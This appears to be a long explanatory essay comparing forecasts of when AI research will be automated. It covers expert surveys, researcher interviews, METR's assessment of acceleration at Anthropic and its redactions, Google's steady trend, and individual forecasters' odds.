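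The institute's panel has also had a wording problem. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panel members predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert said 23% for the rapid scenario, and Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that it would happen. But a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that a majority will. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

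### Half doubt, half disagreement

For many questions, panel members give a range as well as a central estimate. This lets the institute use the sum described earlier to separate each forecaster's own uncertainty from the disagreement between forecasters. In the first three surveys, forecasters' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total and disagreement made up 51%.

Murphy and colleagues report experts' forecasts of the share of American work hours that people will spend using generative AI in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. A quarter of the experts gave a central figure of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The typical expert saw a 25% chance that the share would be below 9% and a 25% chance that it would be above 28%. The range of views among experts was therefore about as wide as the typical expert's own range of uncertainty.

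Forecasters were less certain about 2030 than about 2025, and they disagreed more. The standard deviation of their pooled forecasts, a measure of spread, was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030. Forecasters' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030, and disagreement between them made up the rest. In standard deviations, the typical forecaster's own uncertainty rose from about 5 points to 16, and disagreement rose faster, from about 3 points to 15.

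With an even split, the variance would fall by about half if the experts all came to share the same central estimate but each stayed as uncertain as before. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 30%. In this example, the range would narrow from 22 points either way to about 16.

The 49% and 51% are averages over questions about investment, test scores and the use of AI. Nobody has published the same split for the date of automated research, but disagreement could easily be a larger share there, since it was in the longer-term forecasts of work hours.

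### Six years of progress in two

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025 in cooperation with the same institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters forecast acceleration directly. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018, which would mean progress at three times the earlier pace.

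METR defined the growth between an old model and a new one as how much more computing power developers would need to match the new model using the old methods, with about three months to adapt. No single test can fairly compare two models that differ greatly in ability, so the forecasters had to imagine a panel of experts judging each model's economic value. Even with perfect records of AI development, people could disagree about whether the event had happened.

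The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's main training run were the part of progress most likely to speed up, and that a big acceleration in the supply of computing power was unlikely.

The two medians moved to 20.5% and 18% when the groups supposed that AI beat human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Nearly all of that movement came from the superforecasters. The experts may have moved so little because they already expected AI to do this, or because they thought other obstacles mattered more.

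The superforecasters' answers also put an upper limit on how likely they thought such AI was. If one person had given both of their medians, her 8% would have to include every case in which AI masters month-long projects and progress then triples. Those cases have a probability of 18% × p, where p is the probability she gives to mastery, so p can't be more than 8/18, or 44%. She would therefore think that AI probably wouldn't get this good in time. This is only a rough guide, because a group's medians don't have to be as consistent with each other as one person's views.

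The groups disagreed more about a different scenario, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that scenario, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some of the superforecasters were still much more sceptical.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, but this doesn't settle who was right. The estimate covers only one company, and the earlier pace is from March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The pilot's forecasters compared future progress with a different period, 2018 to 2024.

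The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, cites the pilot when explaining that experts disagree about how much automation could accelerate AI. But the pilot had just 18 participants, and on several questions their answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. METR called the results only suggestive.

### What researchers expect to happen, and where they part

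Interviews can show how researchers reach their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked open questions, such as how the interviewees expected AI to accelerate AI research in the coming years, and whether they expected an intelligence explosion or were sceptical of parts of the idea.

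The researchers mostly agreed about the early steps. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up people's coding, then handles parts of a research project by itself, and eventually runs whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

They disagreed about how hard it would be to build AI that could develop AI by itself, and about what would happen after that. Most of the researchers at leading companies thought the path was clear and that it would take only gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Sixteen of the 25 doubted that progress would accelerate explosively, because of technical limits. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

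Fifteen researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. The AI Futures Project's model makes a similar division between research taste and coding. Two of the researchers, however, thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. A professor thought much of a doctoral student's work was a huge search through possible settings for a model, and saw no obstacle to automating it.

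The agreement is partly due to the definitions the interviewers gave. They described the first milestone as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, which coding assistants were arguably doing already. Their definition of an intelligence explosion was stricter than Chan and colleagues' because it required a process that eventually needs no human intervention. A researcher could believe no such process will occur and still expect AI to compress years of progress into months.

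Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds. The most common answer was better coding, and several people pointed to METR's time horizons. One company researcher wanted to know when AI would reach a 40-hour horizon and guessed it would take another five doublings. METR may never produce this evidence in that form, because its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

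The disagreement between companies and universities may have several causes. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections to rapid progress fail. Others said that people who believe in rapid progress often leave universities to join the companies, and that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Scepticism is a professional habit at universities, and one doctoral student said that a researcher who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion there risks looking like a crackpot. These factors might explain why people hold their views, but they don't show which view is right.

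Company researchers may also have better information. Of the 20 people who clearly answered a question about access to models that could accelerate AI research, half expected companies to keep them for their own use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. If companies do keep them, academics will increasingly base their forecasts on weaker systems than the ones company researchers can use.

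The interviewers looked for people with contrary views but didn't choose participants at random. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. One person created the categories for analysing the interviews, and Claude sorted the participants into positions. The interviews are good evidence of people's reasons but not of how many researchers share them.

### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

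People who volunteer for a survey about AI often already have strong views on it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an open survey of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines human-level AI as AI that beats people at every cognitive task. AI Impacts surveyed published researchers by invitation and got a date of 2042 for a somewhat harder milestone that includes physical tasks.

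Answers varied more in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, as reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian technology site Playtech.ro. About 26% said that AI could already help to create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human help. Another 21% expected this within two years, 35% expected it in 3 to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. The answers differ so much that the researchers were probably picturing different events.

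| Asked | Who answered | Event | Central answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| For 2025 | Volunteers, mostly junior AI professionals | AI beats people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| 2025 | 8 experts and 10 superforecasters | Progress three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | 20% and 8% |
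| April–May 2026 | The institute's experts and superforecasters | A majority of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 and 2047, if this century |
| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI helps to build better AI, with little human help | 26% say already; 21% say within two years |

Even carefully chosen samples can miss important people. The institute drew its panel from lists of about 4,000 people, of whom roughly one in fourteen took part. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the group the institute first set out to reach but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of that group and 28% of those who answered. When the institute reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, its main results hardly changed.

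This kind of correction works only if the company staff who answered think like those who didn't. Staff who have seen a strong unreleased model may be the least free to talk about it, and no weighting can recover their views. The AI Impacts survey has a similar gap because its sample is drawn from people who have published in certain places, and according to Portfolio, leading companies have been publishing less and less there.

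The studies also count quite different people as experts. AI Impacts surveys people who have published AI research. The institute designed its panel to include the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. METR's pilot invited people who had done technical AI research or forecast AI progress. All eight of its experts had some experience of forecasting AI, but only one had a doctorate in computer science.

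Knowing how to build AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the same point. A specialist in one kind of algorithm can publish good papers without thinking much about trends across the field.

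Superforecasters, by contrast, have practice at putting numbers on uncertain events and finding out soon afterwards whether they were right. Most earned the title by ranking in the most accurate 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament on world events, run for the American intelligence agencies. But nobody can practise this way on the automation of AI research, because it has no precedent.

In the institute's panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists and superforecasters gave surprisingly similar forecasts. The superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts in 2025, but in 2026 they gave earlier dates for some milestones. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The two groups were much further apart in the pilot, probably because its experts included people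 who already spent their time forecasting AI. The interviews suggest that where people work also affects their forecasts.

### Why discussion doesn't close the gap

In 2022 the institute tested whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other about catastrophic risks. According to Hadshar, writing with the institute, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters discussed forecasting questions in four stages over four months, with rewards for both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. At the end, the two groups still disagreed widely about the risks from AI.

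One reason is that neither group had a better record than the other, so neither had to defer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Another possible reason, based on the pilot, is that the groups disagree more about the effects of fast AI progress than about the progress itself. The pilot asked about four extreme events, such as the world's energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' median estimate was over 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to suppose that AI progress became three or even ten times faster, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. This would widen the gap between them. If both estimates tripled, for example, 18%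 would become 54% and 0.5% would become 1.5%.

In their written explanations, the experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration implied AGI, and that AGI would change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided over whether the acceleration implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme results. Discussing when AI research will be automated can't resolve the disagreement between the groups, because they would still disagree about how quickly better software changes power stations and factories.

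Forecasters can move closer to agreement when they see a relevant result. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work in biology. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk fell into a notably narrower range after forecasters had seen the results and each other's estimates. Because they saw both, the trial may not explain all of the narrowing. For AI research, the nearest equivalent would be a test of AI on open-ended, month-long projects, the condition under which the pilot's two groups came within three percentage points of each other on the pace of progress.

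## METR's measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

Respondents to these surveys had to guess how much AI was speeding up work inside the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was the main reason. This finding led the AI Futures Project to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

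### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, surveys of employees and forecasts for a future model. It refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's tests of them.

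METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends on rapidly growing computing power.

### Reading a speed-up off an index

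The main evidence that METR could publish is a chart of Anthropic's models' scores over time on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date on which most employees could start using it.

These invented numbers illustrate the method. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 in October 2024, 112 in October 2025 and 136 in October 2026. Scores rose by 12 points in the first year and 24 in the second, so the slope doubled. At the old rate, the company would have reached 136 in October 2027, so it made two years of progress in the second year.

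Equal steps on Epoch's index stand for equal multiplications of ability, so doubling the slope more than doubles the yearly growth. Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, gaining 12 points in a year means 2.4 doublings, or about a fivefold increase in the time horizon, while gaining 24 points means 4.8 doublings, or about a 28-fold increase.

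The same scores can have more than one explanation. If 6 of the second year's 24 points came from one unusually large model, the underlying yearly gain rose only from 12 to 18 points, or 1.5 times. The company would still have made two years of progress in one, but that would not be a reason to expect the same the next year. If instead the first year was unusually slow, and 16 points would have been normal, the second year's 24 points were also only 1.5 times the normal pace. Both doubts apply to Anthropic.

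### What METR found

| What METR compared | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Everything METR saw, by its own judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

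The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. The range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement of all the evidence, including what it couldn't publish. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, mistakenly calls this range a confidence interval, but METR didn't say how likely the true figure was to fall inside it. Most but not all of the people who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

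METR also estimated that about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from AI, but it called this figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for half of the gain, AI alone would make it 1.15 times as fast.

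### A jump or a steeper line

Toby Ord has argued that part of the rise is a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports his reasoning that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a sudden gain. Allowing for such a jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4 times. (The 1.4 in the table comes from a different calculation.) dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well.

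METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but this doesn't fully answer Ord. A company's computing power can grow at a steady average rate while the size of its largest training runs increases in big steps. A twelve-month period that includes one of these steps will show a steeper slope than the long-run trend.

The unreleased models are the best reply to Ord. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace. But three newer models, which Anthropic's staff had and the public didn't, continued the steep rise. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. The three models are not quite independent evidence, though. According to dprkay, two of them share dates with public models, so they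 may be versions of the same underlying models, and they score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than their public counterparts. That is three weeks of progress at the recent pace of about 29 points a year.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the chart isn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. So Ord's objection is a good reason to doubt the 1.9 figure, but a weaker reason to doubt METR's overall judgement.

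### Why the line bent in October 2025

METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. One researcher it interviewed said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Rodriguez also says it began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

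METR's account involves a coincidence. If the slope has been steady since October 2025, and factors other than AI caused much of the initial speed-up, the effect of those factors must have faded about as fast as AI's effect grew. Otherwise the line would have become steeper. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, so the line may be steepening, which a single slope for the whole year would hide.

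The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic may therefore have had the same boost from the same training method, a year later.

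Epoch AI has found a similar pattern across the industry, with three of its four measures of AI ability showing progress speeding up since 2023. The data fit best with a separate trend line for reasoning models, which start higher and improve two to three times as fast as other models. METR found a smaller speed-up across all developers, which also fits the rival explanation. METR thought this difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its competitors had.

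Anthropic's line should stay about as steep as it is now if the new training method is the whole explanation. It should keep getting steeper if AI is increasingly doing the research, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate. One year of scores is too little to show which is happening. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, the growth of training compute.

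### Tasks that are easy to check

METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" because AECI consists of tests with easily checked answers. METR doesn't know how far the doubling extends to vaguer work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

Company data on real research tasks are a reason for caution about METR's result. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. These gaps alone wouldn't affect METR's result, because if models fall short of their test scores by the same factor every year, the scores still give the right rate of improvement. But Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which would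 mean that test scores overstate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is.

Tests can also understate progress. When a model already answers nearly every question correctly, its score has little room to rise, and METR notes that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's tests. The rise in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests of public models showed their abilities rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

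METR also looked for obstacles that could stop further progress within the next 12 months. It found no significant evidence of obstacles in algorithms, data, or chips for training and experiments. But its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information, and it isn't confident in the finding. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Even if correct, the finding would be little evidence about whether progress could become much faster. If a shortage of chips capped progress at 30 times today's speed, for example, a company that had only doubled its speed might not notice the cap.

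### Why twelvefold uplift counts for little

In October, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both figures come from informal emoji polls on the messaging service Slack, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

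Critics had already complained about Anthropic's earlier surveys. After staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift in April, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the staff had been asked and how long they had spent answering. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that the report's survey provided little evidence about risk because of problems including its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

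METR knew about that difficulty from its own trial in 2025. It let software developers use AI on some tasks and not on others, and compared how long the tasks took. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The trial is now a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) said AI was probably speeding up developers more than it had a year earlier. Its newer trial showed some speed-up, but METR considers the data very weak evidence of how large it is. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

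The 2025 trial is a reason to be cautious about self-reports, but the error it found is too small to explain the gap between the staff's estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of 2. Developers in the trial misjudged AI's effect by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting the Slack polls by the same factor would only lower 12 to about 8.

A better explanation is that the polls asked about uplift in people's own work, while METR estimated acceleration for the whole company. A researcher who spends half of each project waiting for experiments can't finish it even twice as fast, however quickly she does the rest. Her answer of 12 could be accurate and still be consistent with METR's estimate.

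Extra work is also worth less than the work researchers were already doing. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and another described giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which ones worked. Suppose a researcher used to test her two best ideas each week, worth 10 units each, and now also tests 18 weaker ones worth 1 unit each. She tests ten times as many ideas, but the value of her work has risen only 1.9 times, from 20 units to 38.

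Counting code has the same problem. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity, but this assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Amy Deng of METR tried to avoid self-reports by analysing 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to METR, this method is meant to give an upper bound on the productivity gain, so it wouldn't show the gain's actual size.

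### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed material. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

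Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a good reason to withhold training methods but a weaker one to withhold forecasts, which need not reveal how Anthropic achieves its gains.

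Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which METR says they must do "much more than would be ideal". In its favour, METR reached a conclusion that it had thought would be surprising, and it published a list of ways in which it could be wrong. It also criticised the redactions, while noting that such criticism could affect its future access to companies. But METR says that even the hidden evidence is hard to interpret, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together.

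The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and would have been equally true of 1.2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

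The difference mattered because Anthropic has set its own warning line at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the line. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the line.

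The planned work also included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Google's steady line

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a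 major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

Google's statements are compatible if AI is making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For example, its index might have risen by 12 points a year in the past, and the growing difficulty might have cut this to 9 without AI. If AI's help keeps the rise at 12, progress is a third faster than it would have been, but the trend looks unchanged. For the same reason, METR's comparison with Anthropic's past could understate how much AI is helping there. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant work done after the October report, and a remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured trend.

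Google and Anthropic may also have been improving at different rates before. Suppose that both now gain 24 points a year, but Anthropic used to gain 12 and Google 22. Anthropic would report that its rate had doubled, while Google's would have risen by only 9%, too little to notice in noisy scores. Google's earlier rate would have been higher if it got its boost from reasoning models sooner, as nostalgebraist argues OpenAI did.

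The companies may also actually differ in how much they gain from AI. In August, AI was finishing 26% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, while at Google about 12% of code changes needed no steering or contribution from a person. These percentages measure different things, so they are only weak evidence of a difference. METR's estimate for Anthropic rose when METR added models that were only weeks or months old, so if the Google index left out Google's newest internal models, it could have missed an acceleration that was just beginning there.

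## The same evidence, different odds

On 27 November 2026, three weeks after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel released a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they mainly disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. They agreed about much more than Patel had expected.

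### Two events behind one disagreement

In the conversation, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. In this scenario, the supply of chips and data is fixed, apart from data that AI generates. Better AI uses these resources far more efficiently to improve AI, and the loop runs through many factors of ten before it fizzles out. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Patel's figure is the top of Erdil's range, and his deadline is eleven months earlier.

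Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, but said it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would then probably speed up a lot, though he was less sure about that. Once it sped up, he expected today's weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly. Patel summarized him as expecting superintelligence next year, which sounds firmer than "slightly more likely than not".

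His forecast therefore depends on both automation and acceleration. If he gives automation an 80% chance of coming early enough, he must give acceleration at least a 63% chance of following to put the explosion above 50%. Erdil could get to 20% by agreeing about automation and giving acceleration a 25% chance, or by agreeing about acceleration and giving automation a 32% chance.

Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in the software-only singularity, which suggests that he doubts the acceleration. But his median for full automation is 2040, so he probably also doubts that automation is close. The two doubts are related because AI already helps with research before it can do all of it, so anyone who expects this help to have little effect will also expect full automation to take longer.

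Erdil's main reason is that the evidence is too weak to support high odds. The evidence on returns to research effort is weak, with estimates on both sides of the threshold. But weak evidence doesn't support low odds either. It leaves people close to the odds they started with, and those differ. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives the sceptics' starting point, which is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a claim that one is coming needs extraordinary evidence. Someone who starts instead from the recent speed-up at Anthropic will ask what could stop it.

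Erdil's own views have changed a lot. In April 2025 he expected AGI in 2045 or later and did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025).

The remaining gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil is smaller than it looks. Going from 20% to 50% takes evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, while going from 2% to 20% would take evidence about twelve times as likely. By a rough calculation, Lifland's revision in November took evidence eight or nine times as likely, so his view changed more in three months than Kokotajlo's and Erdil's now differ.

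Patel also asked both men what they expected in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo presumably expects this too, so AI reaching that level would be little evidence for one man's forecast over the other's. If AI still can't do these things at the end of 2027, even Erdil will have been too optimistic about the near term.

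### Odds that fell and rose again

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has several times estimated the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. His estimate was about 25% at the start of 2025, about 15% later that year, and about 26% in April 2026. He explained the drop to 15% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

Greenblatt gave a slightly higher chance, 30%, to an easier milestone he calls parity, the point at which a company would rather lay off everyone who works on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. He defines full automation as the point at which those layoffs would slow the company by only about 5%.

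Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives Greenblatt's reasons for the increase. AI had become much better than he expected at huge software projects whose results are easy to check. The AI writes its own tests and revises the code until it passes them, so a mistake rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt estimated that the AI's 50% time horizon on such projects was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be four times as long.

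Greenblatt's own trials show why he didn't raise his odds further. On two large software projects, AI working almost alone did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On an AI research task, where it had to improve something people had already optimised well, it made progress worth between a few days and just over a week of work. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. Most AI research is more like this task than the software projects, because testing an idea is expensive or judging the result takes skill. He thought AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

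Others infer higher odds from the same benchmarks. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. That is more than twice Greenblatt's figure for nearly the same outcome. In October, Clark said that 2027 had become more likely than 2028.

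Clark changed his mind partly because of TasteVal, a new test of research judgement described in NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). It compares AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks from real AI development. The best model beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt, and AI's scores for taste had been doubling about every three months. This is evidence against Greenblatt's view that judgement improves slowly, but TasteVal only covers designing experiments and interpreting the results, not choosing which problem to work on.

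In August, Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats everyone at any job in about 2033. He also said that if he saw AI research automated, he would probably expect the more capable AI within a year. These statements are consistent because the gap between two median dates can be much longer than the median wait between the events. Suppose each of two independent steps is equally likely to take one, three or eight years. The median for each step is three years, but the median for both together is nine. The gap between the median dates is therefore six years, twice the median wait for the second step.

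These odds may already be out of date. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2 times.

### A quarter by 2027, a quarter after 2045

Scott Alexander has given one of the widest spreads. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and puts the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. The post is undated, but his median is close to the one Lifland gave in January 2026, so he probably wrote it before the November revisions.

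Each part of the spread reflects a different scenario. The early dates come from extending current trends. Alexander thinks AI is in a sense already clever enough but falls short because it gets confused, makes things up and has a poor grasp of its situation, though it is improving on all three. Self-improvement could bring the date forward, but he calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his model.

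The dates around the 2030s and 2040s allow for obstacles. Progress could slow near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from, or AI might need a better way to keep learning on the job. The last quarter mostly covers the possibility that he is fundamentally wrong about everything. Leaving out that possibility, as most computer models do, narrows the range of a forecast without adding any knowledge.

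| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Odds or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 |
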